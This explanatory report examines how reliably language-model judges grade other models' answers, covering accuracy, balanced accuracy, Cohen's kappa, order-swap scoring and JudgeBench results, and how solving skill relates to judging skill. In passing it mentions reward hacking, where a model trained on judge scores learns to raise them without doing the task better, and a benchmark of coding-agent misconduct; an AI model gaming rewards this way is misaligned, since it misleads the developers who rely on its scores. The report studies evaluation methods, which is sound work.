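# How reliable language-model judges are when they cannot work out the correct answer themselves

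## What a language-model judge does and how its accuracy is measured

A language-model judge is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that grades the answers of another language model, called the candidate. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because no simple program can grade an essay or a page of medical advice.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged two answers to an arithmetic problem. A customer buys five novels at 20 dollars each, three history books at 30 and two philosophy books at 45. The correct total is 280 dollars, but one answer gave 115 and the other 295. GPT-4 ‌correctly calculated the subtotals as 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 and declared the second answer correct. When the researchers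 gave GPT-4 the same problem without showing it either answer, it got 280.

GPT-4 could therefore have re-derived the answer, that is, reached it independently while judging, by reasoning, calculation or recall. On many questions a judge cannot do this. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) shows a pair of answers about how much information a noisy channel can carry when its output power is limited. One answer applies the limit to the input signal and gets 0.7925 bits. The other first subtracts the noise power from the limit and gets 0.5 bits, which is correct. Both answers are short and fluent, and both use a standard formula. This makes them a difficult pair, meaning that anyone who cannot do the derivation will find it hard to see which is correct.

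Other groups were also trying out language models as judges in 2023, but Zheng and colleagues named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and made the first systematic study of it. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from roleplay to math, and ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on the first turn of MT-Bench 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

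### Grading formats

In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers to a question and picks the better one. The standard prompt from 2023 instructs the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, give a brief explanation, and then output A, B or a tie. In single grading, the judge sees one answer and marks it correct or incorrect, or scores it on a scale such as 1 to 10. Many newer setups add a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one.

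Either format can include a reference, an answer shown to the judge as the correct one to grade against. A reference changes the task considerably. For the bookstore question, a judge given "280 dollars" only has to compare numbers.

Pairwise grading takes many more verdicts as the number of candidates grows, since ten candidates make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single grading needs only one verdict per answer, but it can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Some tasks require an absolute score, such as giving partial credit for a student's proof, which *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies. Knowing that the proof is better than another student's does little to help a teacher decide how much credit to give.

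### What people use judges for

The oldest use of language-model judges is scoring benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions on which developers compare models. The judge grades every answer, and each model's score is its share of correct answers or wins.

Developers also use judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and is adjusted to favor answers with higher rewards. An automatic checker can compute the reward for many math problems, but not for open-ended medical or scientific questions. For those questions, *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes developers using a judge's rubric-based score as the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a judge to train a model that predicts how a software environment will respond. The judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. For part of the data, a rule-based program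 also checks the result to guard against reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores without doing the task better.

The last large use is choosing among samples, where a model answers the same question several times and the judge picks which answer to keep. The grading format matters a lot for this use. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had the August 2025 version of GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 values, so two answers to the same question tied in about two thirds of comparisons. Across 5,000 questions with four answers each, keeping the top-scored answer achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

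The same scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the quality labels across the whole dataset. Most of that came from agreement about which questions tended to draw good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between four answers to one question. When GPT-5 instead compared answers side by side, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%. Accuracy, with each tie counted as half right, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, so neither accuracy figure is a fair estimate for close calls. On pairs that had tied under separate scoring although the labels favoured one answer, the side-by-side verdict was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often tell apart answers to which it had given the same score.

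### Where the correct labels come from

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need answers whose quality they already know. Exam and competition questions come with answer keys, and test suites run programs and check their output. JudgeBench uses both. These labels are objective but not always correct. Tan and colleagues found that their automatic checker had marked some correct answers wrong because of their formatting, and they discarded every answer on which the checker disagreed with a second check by a language model.

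When there is no answer key, experts can label the responses. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics, includes a file for testing judges that contains 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 responses. But physicians don't always agree. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians per case decided whether an answer met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 items with identical wording. A judge that agrees with one physician about 75% of the time is therefore doing about as well as a second physician would, and some of the judgments counted as errors may be correct.

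Crowd preferences are the cheapest and most plentiful labels. Chatbot Arena collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. Each vote records which answer a visitor preferred. On hard questions, the preferred answer can be wrong, because people under time pressure may choose the more plausible answer or simply the longer one. High agreement with crowd votes is therefore good evidence that a judge can predict people's preferences, but weak evidence that it can identify correct answers, since it may be making the same mistakes as the crowd.

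### Accuracy, and what it hides

Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the labels. In single grading it blends two rates that can lie far apart. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the two:

balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2

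*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows why the distinction matters. In the study, 14 models checked feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of these judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be about 91% accurate, compared with about 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything.

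The order reverses under balanced accuracy, which is 60.5% for the first judge and 50% for the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least agreeable of the 14, accepted 83.8% of the valid items and rejected 53.5% of the invalid ones, giving an accuracy of about 82% and a balanced accuracy of about 69%. It had the lowest accuracy of these three judges but was the only one that rejected more than half of the invalid items.

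In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy for single grading because it does not change with the mix of correct and incorrect answers. They consider plain accuracy adequate for pairwise grading, since each pair has one better and one worse answer and the labels are therefore balanced by design.

The same two rates determine how far a judge distorts a benchmark. A judge accepts most of the correct answers and, by mistake, some of the incorrect ones:

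share accepted = true positive rate × share correct + (1 − true negative rate) × share incorrect

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers (its true positive rate) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its true negative rate). If a candidate is right 40% of the time, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 54%. A candidate that is right 60% of the time scores 66%. The measured gap is 12 points instead of the true 20, and both scores are too high. When true accuracy is above 75%, the measured score is too low.

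Anyone who knows the two rates can undo this by solving the equation for the share of correct answers. Estimating the rates takes human labels. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels were needed for a 95% interval narrower than ten points. The correction also assumes that the rates measured on the labelled answers hold for the candidate under test, which would be false if the judge were more lenient toward some candidates than others.

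### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this expected agreement and rescales what is left, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose a judge and a human agree on 85% of answers, and each calls half of the answers correct. By chance, they would both say "correct" on a quarter of the answers and both say "incorrect" on another quarter, so expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If each instead calls 80% of the answers correct and they still agree on 85%, expected agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. If each calls 90% of the answers correct, with the same 85% agreement, kappa is about 0.17.

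When one label is very rare, kappa can be negative even though agreement is high. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes this paradox, which is familiar from medical statistics. If two raters each reject five of the same hundred answers but have no rejections in common, they agree on 90% of the answers and have a kappa of about −0.05. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which used judges to look for misconduct by coding agents, attributed most of its negative kappas to this effect, because some kinds of misconduct hardly ever occurred. A low kappa may therefore reflect a poor judge or very uneven label frequencies, and readers need those frequencies to tell which.

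Collot and colleagues go further and argue that kappa is the wrong tool whenever the truth is known, because it was made for comparing two fallible raters. That seems right when the labels come from an answer key. When the labels are opinions, kappa allows a fair comparison between judge and human on the same items. The two physicians in *JHealthBench-L*, for example, have a kappa of 0.51 with each other.

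Kappa and accuracy also need to cover the same items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation, cannot account for the gap. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), chance agreement is one third, so raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.77. The more likely cause is ties, because the raw figure leaves out every pair that the human called a tie. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's agreement with experts fell from 85% to 66% once ties were counted, which gives a kappa of 0.49 at the same chance level.

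### Order swaps and the meaning of chance

A judge's verdict on a pair can depend on which answer comes first. The usual precaution is an order swap, in which the judge sees the same pair twice, with the answers in opposite order. Zheng and colleagues counted an answer as the winner only if the judge preferred it both times, and called everything else a tie. JudgeBench, where one answer is always right and the other wrong, counts a verdict as correct if the judge picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. If the judge picks a different answer each time or calls a tie twice, the verdict counts as wrong.

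This rule changes the score a judge would get by guessing. A judge that flips a coin each time picks the right answer both times on only a quarter of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero because it contradicts itself on every pair. The table gives the expected scores of several judges whose choices don't depend on which answer is correct, counting ties in the single-order column as wrong.

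| How the judge decides | One order, chosen at random | Both orders, JudgeBench rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Picks A, B or tie at random | 33% | 33% |
| Follows a feature unrelated to correctness | 50% | 50% |
| Scores each answer separately, at random, without ties | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row applies to reward models, which developers train to score each answer separately. The order of the answers cannot affect these scores, so the baseline stays at 50%. Tan and colleagues also use 50% as the random-guessing baseline for prompted judges. That baseline is correct for a judge with a consistent but irrelevant preference, but it is too high for one that guesses at random, so a score below 50% under this rule does not necessarily mean that a judge is worse than chance.

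Two studies can report very different scores for the same judge on the same pairs if they use different scoring rules. Suppose a judge recognises the better answer in 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest. If it sees each pair once, in random order, it scores 70%. Under the both-orders rule, it scores 55% if its guesses are coin flips and 40% if it always picks the first answer when guessing.

Researchers therefore often report the swap results separately. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same after the swap, and the flip rate is the share on which it changes. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) also measures how often, among the inconsistent pairs, the judge chose whichever answer came first. A value of 50% suggests indecision, and a value far from 50% suggests that the judge favors one position.

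Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Self-preference is a tendency for a judge to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. Swapping the order of two answers exposes only position bias, because the swap doesn't change which answer is longer or which one the judge wrote.

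## How a judge checks an answer by solving the problem itself

When a judge grades a math answer without a reference, it often works out its own solution in its explanation. It then compares its result with the candidate's final answer and accepts the candidate if the two match. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) told their judges only to identify mistakes and to think before giving a verdict, but the judges tended to solve the problem anyway.

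One of their problems gives Alice and Bob a bag each, with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag into hers. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? Bob has six balls when he draws, two of them in the colour Alice gave him, and returning either one restores the match, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got this right. GPT-4o, as the judge, decided that Bob had to return the very ball Alice had given him, put the probability at 1/5, and rejected the correct answer. (One ball in six would have been 1/6, so the judge's answer didn't even follow from its own argument.)

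Alternatively, the judge can check whether each line of the candidate's solution follows from the ones before it, and reject the solution if one doesn't. Unlike comparing final answers, this can expose a bad argument behind a right answer. But it is poor at catching omissions, such as a forgotten case, because every line the candidate wrote may still be valid. The judge will notice the gap only if it has worked out for itself which cases there are.

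### Why checking is sometimes easier than solving

For some problems, the answer itself contains what a judge needs to confirm it. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take an enormous amount of work, but a judge can easily check proposed factors by multiplying them together. Anyone can also check the rows, columns and boxes of a completed sudoku without knowing how to solve the puzzle.

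The bookstore question from the 2023 study has no such shortcut, so a judge can confirm "280 dollars" only by adding up the prices again. The same is true of most counting and probability problems, where an answer of 1/3 looks no more correct than 1/5. Some problems are easy to check only in part. If a question asks for the largest possible value, a judge can easily verify an example that reaches the candidate's value, but showing that nothing larger is possible may be the whole difficulty of the problem.

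With recall, by contrast, a model might recognise a fact that it cannot reliably produce. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to a person picking a name from a list after failing to remember it. The model can give a verdict by choosing between a few tokens, such as "true" and "false", but an answer is a longer sequence, and the model can go wrong at any token.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured which of nine tasks benefit most from a judge. They tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, and measured how much accuracy rises if a candidate keeps answering until the judge accepts. The gains were consistently larger on mathematical and logical tasks, and judges were generally more accurate on tasks that models could solve.

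### A simple model of solving and comparing

The following model is an illustration and isn't fitted to any data. A judge sees one correct and one incorrect answer to a problem and solves the problem itself. With probability p its own answer matches the correct response, and it picks that one. With probability q its own answer matches the incorrect response, and it picks that one instead. Otherwise its answer matches neither, and it guesses:

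accuracy = p + (1 − p − q) / 2

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, accuracy is 0.8 + 0.1/2, or 85%. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, it is 0.2 + 0.3/2, or 35%, which is worse than guessing at random.

The formula can also be written as 1/2 + (p − q)/2. A judge therefore falls below chance exactly when it is more likely to reach the candidate's wrong answer than the correct one. A judge that solves only 20% of problems still scores 60%, which is above chance, if it never reaches the candidate's wrong answer.

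The value of q depends heavily on the number of possible answers. If a judge is right 20% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other options, q is about 0.27 and accuracy is 47% with four options. With ten options, q is about 0.09 and accuracy is 56%. When the answer can be any number, q should be close to zero unless the problem leads both models to the same mistake. Similar models probably make the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that a judge helped less the more its solutions resembled the candidate's, and that it helped least when grading its own answers.

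The same arithmetic applies when a judge grades one answer at a time and accepts it only if it matches the judge's own. The true positive rate is then p and the true negative rate is 1 − q, so balanced accuracy is again 1/2 + (p − q)/2. The judge that scored 35% would accept a fifth of the correct answers and reject half of the incorrect ones.

Real judges also look at the candidate's reasoning and may recheck their own work when their answer matches neither response, but the model leaves out both.

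### Fifteen models as candidates and judges

Zhou and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how solving skill affects judging. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all from 2024 and 2025. Every model both answered the questions and judged answers. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 math problems, from grade school to olympiad level, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 multiple-choice problems in logic, reading and science.

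Each model answered each problem 64 times. Its share of correct answers is its solving rate, and the average solving rate of all 15 models shows how hard the problem is. The judges then graded eight of each model's answers to each problem, four correct and four incorrect where possible, one at a time and without a reference answer.

#### Harder problems

As problems got harder, the true positive rate fell steadily in all three domains, but the true negative rate showed no clear trend. The simple model may explain this difference. A judge that cannot solve a problem will reject correct answers because they differ from its own wrong answer, and it will also reject most incorrect answers for the same reason.

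To test this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's verdicts with the correct answer at hand. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. This figure may overstate how often such mistakes caused the rejections, because GPT-4.1-mini's instructions counted even a partial or implied solution, and a judge that rejects a correct answer is likely to write something false whatever its reason for the rejection. Even with this broad count, about 60% of the wrongful rejections contained no such mistake.

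A judge's apparent mistake sometimes comes from a different reading of the task. One problem states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The label is "uncertain", because no premise rules out an animal being both. Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge, answered "no" and rejected a candidate's answer of "uncertain".

#### Stronger candidates

The candidate's strength had a large effect on the true negative rate. On math, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every candidate had answered incorrectly at least once, so the difference was not due to the stronger model's errors coming from harder problems.

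In one example from the paper, two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. The sum is even if both numbers are odd (probability 25/36) or both are 2 (probability 1/36), so the answer is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but also added the probability of an odd sum, and concluded that the sum is always even. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, detected the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the answer. The other candidate, GPT-4o, left out the case where both people choose 2 and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this, and its explanation left out the same case.

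A judge that always solved the problem and compared answers would have rejected both. This judge could solve the problem, but did so only when the candidate's answer contained a visible error. GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 incorrect answers for such errors (contradictions, basic calculation errors and missing final answers) and found fewer of them the stronger the candidate was. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) also reports that judges passed answers at significantly different rates depending on whether they could see the candidate's reasoning.

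A second possible cause is that a stronger model's answers get higher scores overall, without its errors being harder to tell from its correct answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) tested 19 reward models on a math benchmark, with a fixed score as the pass mark. Under 16 of the 19, incorrect answers from Llama-3.1-70B passed more often than those from Llama-3.1-8B. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted the pass mark so that each candidate's correct answers passed equally often. Something similar may also explain the 2025 results, where the true positive rate approached 1 for the strongest candidates while the true negative rate fell. A prompted judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" has no pass mark to adjust, so its users still have the problem whichever cause is responsible.

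#### Better solvers

Averaged over all problems, a judge's balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the rate at which it solved the problems itself, consistent with earlier work such as JudgeBench. The relationship was less regular when the problems were split by difficulty.

On medium problems, which the 15 models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with solving accuracy (correlation above 0.9), but the slope was shallow. In math, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 0.75 as a judge, while a model that solved about half of them reached about 0.70. The simple model would predict a gap of 15 points rather than 5 if q were the same for both, so most of the extra solving skill did not make the verdicts more accurate.

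On hard math problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 however good the judge was. In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. Zhou and colleagues say the plateau occurred because even the best of these models was not good enough at the problems, but that doesn't explain why a 20-point advantage in solving them made no difference. Either the better solver's remaining errors matched the candidates' errors more often, or it made less use of its own solutions. The published results don't show which.

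In the logic, reading and science domain, judges' balanced accuracy fell below 50% on hard problems. Some of these questions have only three options, two of them wrong. A judge that always picks a wrong option, and accepts only answers that match its own, rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones. Its true positive rate is then 0 and its true negative rate about 0.5, for a balanced accuracy of about 25%. This effect did not appear on the math problems, which have open-ended answers, or on the knowledge questions, which have ten options.

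On the easiest math problems, solving skill no longer explained why some judges were more accurate than others. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about ten points. Accuracy there depended on whether the judge noticed subtle errors in work that looked sound.

Paying for a stronger judge therefore doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to filter the candidates' math answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest and hardest problems and with strong candidates. In those conditions, neither judge raised accuracy by more than about ten points.

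#### Judges that reason at length

Most of the 15 judges wrote fairly short explanations. The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. As with the other judges, the true positive rate rose as problems got easier, and stronger candidates' errors were harder to catch. But the true negative rate also rose on easier problems, which it had not done for the other judges. This would make sense if longer reasoning leads a judge to finish its own solution more often, because a correct solution exposes any wrong answer.

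The effects of problem difficulty and candidate strength also held for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from 2025, and for Qwen2.5-72B when the prompt required it to solve each problem before grading.

### Judges that can solve a problem and still misjudge it

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges choose the wrong answer to problems they can solve. Models attempted a set of problems, then chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each. On the problems a model had solved, it chose the incorrect answer 14.9% to 35.2% of the time, depending on the model. In a second analysis, averaged over three sets of math, science and general-knowledge questions, the rate was 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 30.2% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model.

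In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1. Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so (8, 2) lies on the graph of y = f(x), and its coordinates add up to 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this correctly on its own. But as a judge, it praised an answer that halved the 4 to get (2, 2) and a sum of 4, and criticised the correct answer for using a point that "is not derived from the given transformation steps".

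Part of this gap is probably an artefact, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck and then count as having solved a problem it doesn't understand. The results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, fit this explanation. The two small judges chose wrongly on 44.5% and 47.2% of the GPQA questions they had answered correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On math, where lucky answers are rarer, the rates were 33.7% and 15.3%.

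Training can narrow the gap. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its own solution before its verdict and rewarded it for getting both right, which cut the rate from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only correct verdicts cut it to 30.4%. Rewarding only correct solutions raised it to 44.5%, so having a small model solve the problem while judging helped little unless training also tied the verdict to the solution.

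Prompting can also have a large effect. In an experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026), the same judge accepted 71.9% of wrong grade-school math answers when told to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only exact matches can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems.

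*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports a small test of Claude Opus 4.8 on coding tasks. Solving the problem first improved the model's judgments when its own program was correct and worsened them when the program was wrong. The method is also rare in practice. None of the 24 default judge configurations Gozel examined from widely used evaluation software made the judge commit to an answer before comparing.

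### Newer judges and the checking of steps

The judges in *Variation in Verification* are much less capable than those of 2026. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested what more recent judges respond to when they grade a full solution. They took 720 correct solutions to competition and exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and introduced errors into the reasoning and the final answer separately. Two of the judges, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B, date from 2026, and the third, R1-distill, is an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025. All three were told to assess the reasoning as well as the answer. The table shows the share of solutions that each judge accepted.

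| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle changed, final answer still correct | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because the edited number may sometimes not have affected later steps, and a lenient judge could treat it as a typo. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also led to a drop of only 3 to 8 points.

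In the last two rows, the final answer is wrong in both cases, so a judge that solved each problem and compared final answers would treat them alike. Qwen3.6 accepted 34% of the solutions whose final answer contradicted the reasoning and 54% of those in which the same wrong number appeared throughout. Many of its rejections must therefore have come from noticing the contradiction, which doesn't require solving the problem. V4-Flash showed the same pattern more weakly, while R1-distill accepted most of the wrong answers in either form.

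A judge cannot check a proof by comparing final answers, because the statement to be proved is already given. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, averaged over three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These judges did clearly better than the plateau of 0.65 might suggest, but on different problems and a different task. The study didn't measure how often each judge could solve the problems, so it cannot show whether judging skill still follows solving skill in the way Zhou and colleagues found.

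The study by Naik and colleagues shows how checking steps goes wrong. The smaller judges rejected correct proofs about as often as the two frontier models did, but their true negative rate, the share of flawed proofs they rejected, was 13.3 points lower on average. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, repeated a proof's invalid argument and declared it sound. In another, it supplied a missing justification itself and then passed the proof as if the candidate had written it. Naik and colleagues found both kinds of failure in all the models. The second is a side effect of being able to solve the problem, since the judge uses its own knowledge to fill a gap it should have reported.

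A stricter prompt that required step-by-step grading caught nearly all the flawed proofs, but it also led judges to reject many correct ones and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3 points. A more targeted prompt used the judge's tendency to repair proofs by instructing it to fix the proof and then mark it as incorrect if the fix was more than trivial. With 12 such specialised prompts, the smaller GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 known errors with at least one of them, compared with 108 for the strictest prompt alone.

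## Accuracy on difficult math, code and reasoning pairs

Difficult pairs, like the two answers about the noisy channel, are slow to collect by hand, so Tan and colleagues generated the pairs in JudgeBench automatically. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and checked each attempt with an answer key or test suite. They dropped every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each remaining question.

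This produced 350 pairs. Of these, 154 answer knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with up to ten options each. Another 98 answer logic puzzles and similar reasoning problems, 56 answer competition math problems, and 42 are programs for coding contests.

Because GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, a judge can't find the correct one by recognising which model writes better. But the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o to judge, because they come from questions it answered both correctly and incorrectly. To check, the researchers built 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on its own pairs (56.6%) than on Claude's (53.9%), and three weaker judges also scored lower on Claude's. Claude's pairs therefore seem to be harder in general, and hardest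 for Claude.

### What the 2024 scores mean

GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench when the prompt asked only for the better answer, and 56.6% when the prompt made it write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe such scores as just slightly better than random guessing, but whether that is right depends on how GPT-4o behaved when it couldn't tell the answers apart.

JudgeBench gives credit only for correct verdicts that stay the same when the order of the two answers is swapped. Suppose GPT-4o, which scored 50.9%, recognised the correct answer in some pairs and had no idea about the rest. The share it recognised then depends on how it chose in the rest. If it followed a consistent but irrelevant preference, such as a liking for one style, it recognised the correct answer in only about 2% of all pairs. If it chose at random each time, it recognised about 34%. If it always chose the answer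 in the same position, it recognised 51%.

In 2026, Norman and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same pairs, scoring one verdict per pair, and it was right 66.7% of the time. When each pair appears only once, all three kinds of guessing succeed about half the time, provided the correct answer comes first in about half of the pairs. A score of 66.7% then means that GPT-4o recognised the correct answer in about 33% of pairs. The prompts differed from those in the earlier test, so the close match with the coin-flip figure may be partly luck, but a third is a more plausible estimate than 2%.

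The scoring rule also affects the comparison with reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 64.3%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Tan and colleagues concluded that reward models were on par with much more powerful language models. But when a reward model guesses, it is marked correct half the time on average, because swapping the order of the two answers cannot change its scores. Its 64.3% therefore means it recognised the correct answer in about 29% of the pairs. Claude could have recognised anywhere from 29% to 64% to get the same score, or 52% if it guessed at random in each order.

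### What longer reasoning changed

The largest gains on JudgeBench came from models that reason at length before answering. The table shows scores under the both-orders rule. Every judge except the one in the first row was prompted to give its own answer first. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, has an adjustable effort level.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Code | All pairs |
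|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44% | 48% | 66% | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 83% | 80% | 93% | 73% |
| o3-mini (low) | 63% | 69% | 84% | 83% | 71% |
| o3-mini (high) | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% | 81% |

Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high added 20 points on reasoning and 17 on code, but only about 5 on knowledge. This may be because thinking cannot replace missing knowledge. A logic puzzle contains everything a judge needs to solve it, so more thinking helps, while a legal question may depend on a fact the model never learned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results fit this explanation. It did not reason at length, yet it matched o3-mini (low) on knowledge and fell far behind it on code.

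DeepSeek-R1, a very large reasoning model, scored even lower on knowledge than o3-mini, at 59%. This suggests that the gap isn't due only to o3-mini's small size, though a small model probably does know fewer facts than a large one.

Wrong answer keys probably don't explain most of the gap, though they could lower the knowledge scores, since a judge that reasons correctly loses credit when the key is mistaken. In a later test by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning gave a wrong verdict or a tie on roughly 22 of the 350 pairs (the number of ties is an estimate). Even if all 22 were knowledge pairs, Opus 4.6 would have agreed with the key on about 86% of the knowledge pairs, and the order swap would lower that by only a few points.

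*JudgeProfile* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It lists two JudgeBench scores for Moonshot's Kimi-K3, 93.5% and 80.5%. Both match a whole number of pairs out of 154 but not out of 350, so they are probably scores on the 154 knowledge pairs rather than the full set of 350.

Missing knowledge is therefore the best explanation for o3-mini's 68%. It is less certain that the newer models have more knowledge overall, because the exam questions and answer keys are public and may have been in their training data.

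### Solving compared with judging

Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the JudgeBench questions directly. Each model's overall accuracy at solving was close to its accuracy at judging, but the gap varied by category. In each cell below, the first figure is solving accuracy and the second is judging accuracy.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 / 51% | 53 / 54% | 59 / 75% | 74 / 60% |
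| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61 / 62% | 62 / 66% | 61 / 66% | 88 / 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 / 56% | 63 / 54% | 68 / 70% | 67 / 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 / 49% | 43 / 43% | 38 / 64% | 64 / 26% |

The published table gives Llama's solving accuracy as 67.86% on reasoning and 63.27% on math. These figures appear to be swapped, because 67.86% is 38 of the 56 math problems and does not match any whole number of the 98 reasoning problems. The table above shows them in what is probably the right order. With this correction, Llama's accuracy at judging math is two points higher than its accuracy at solving it, rather than six.

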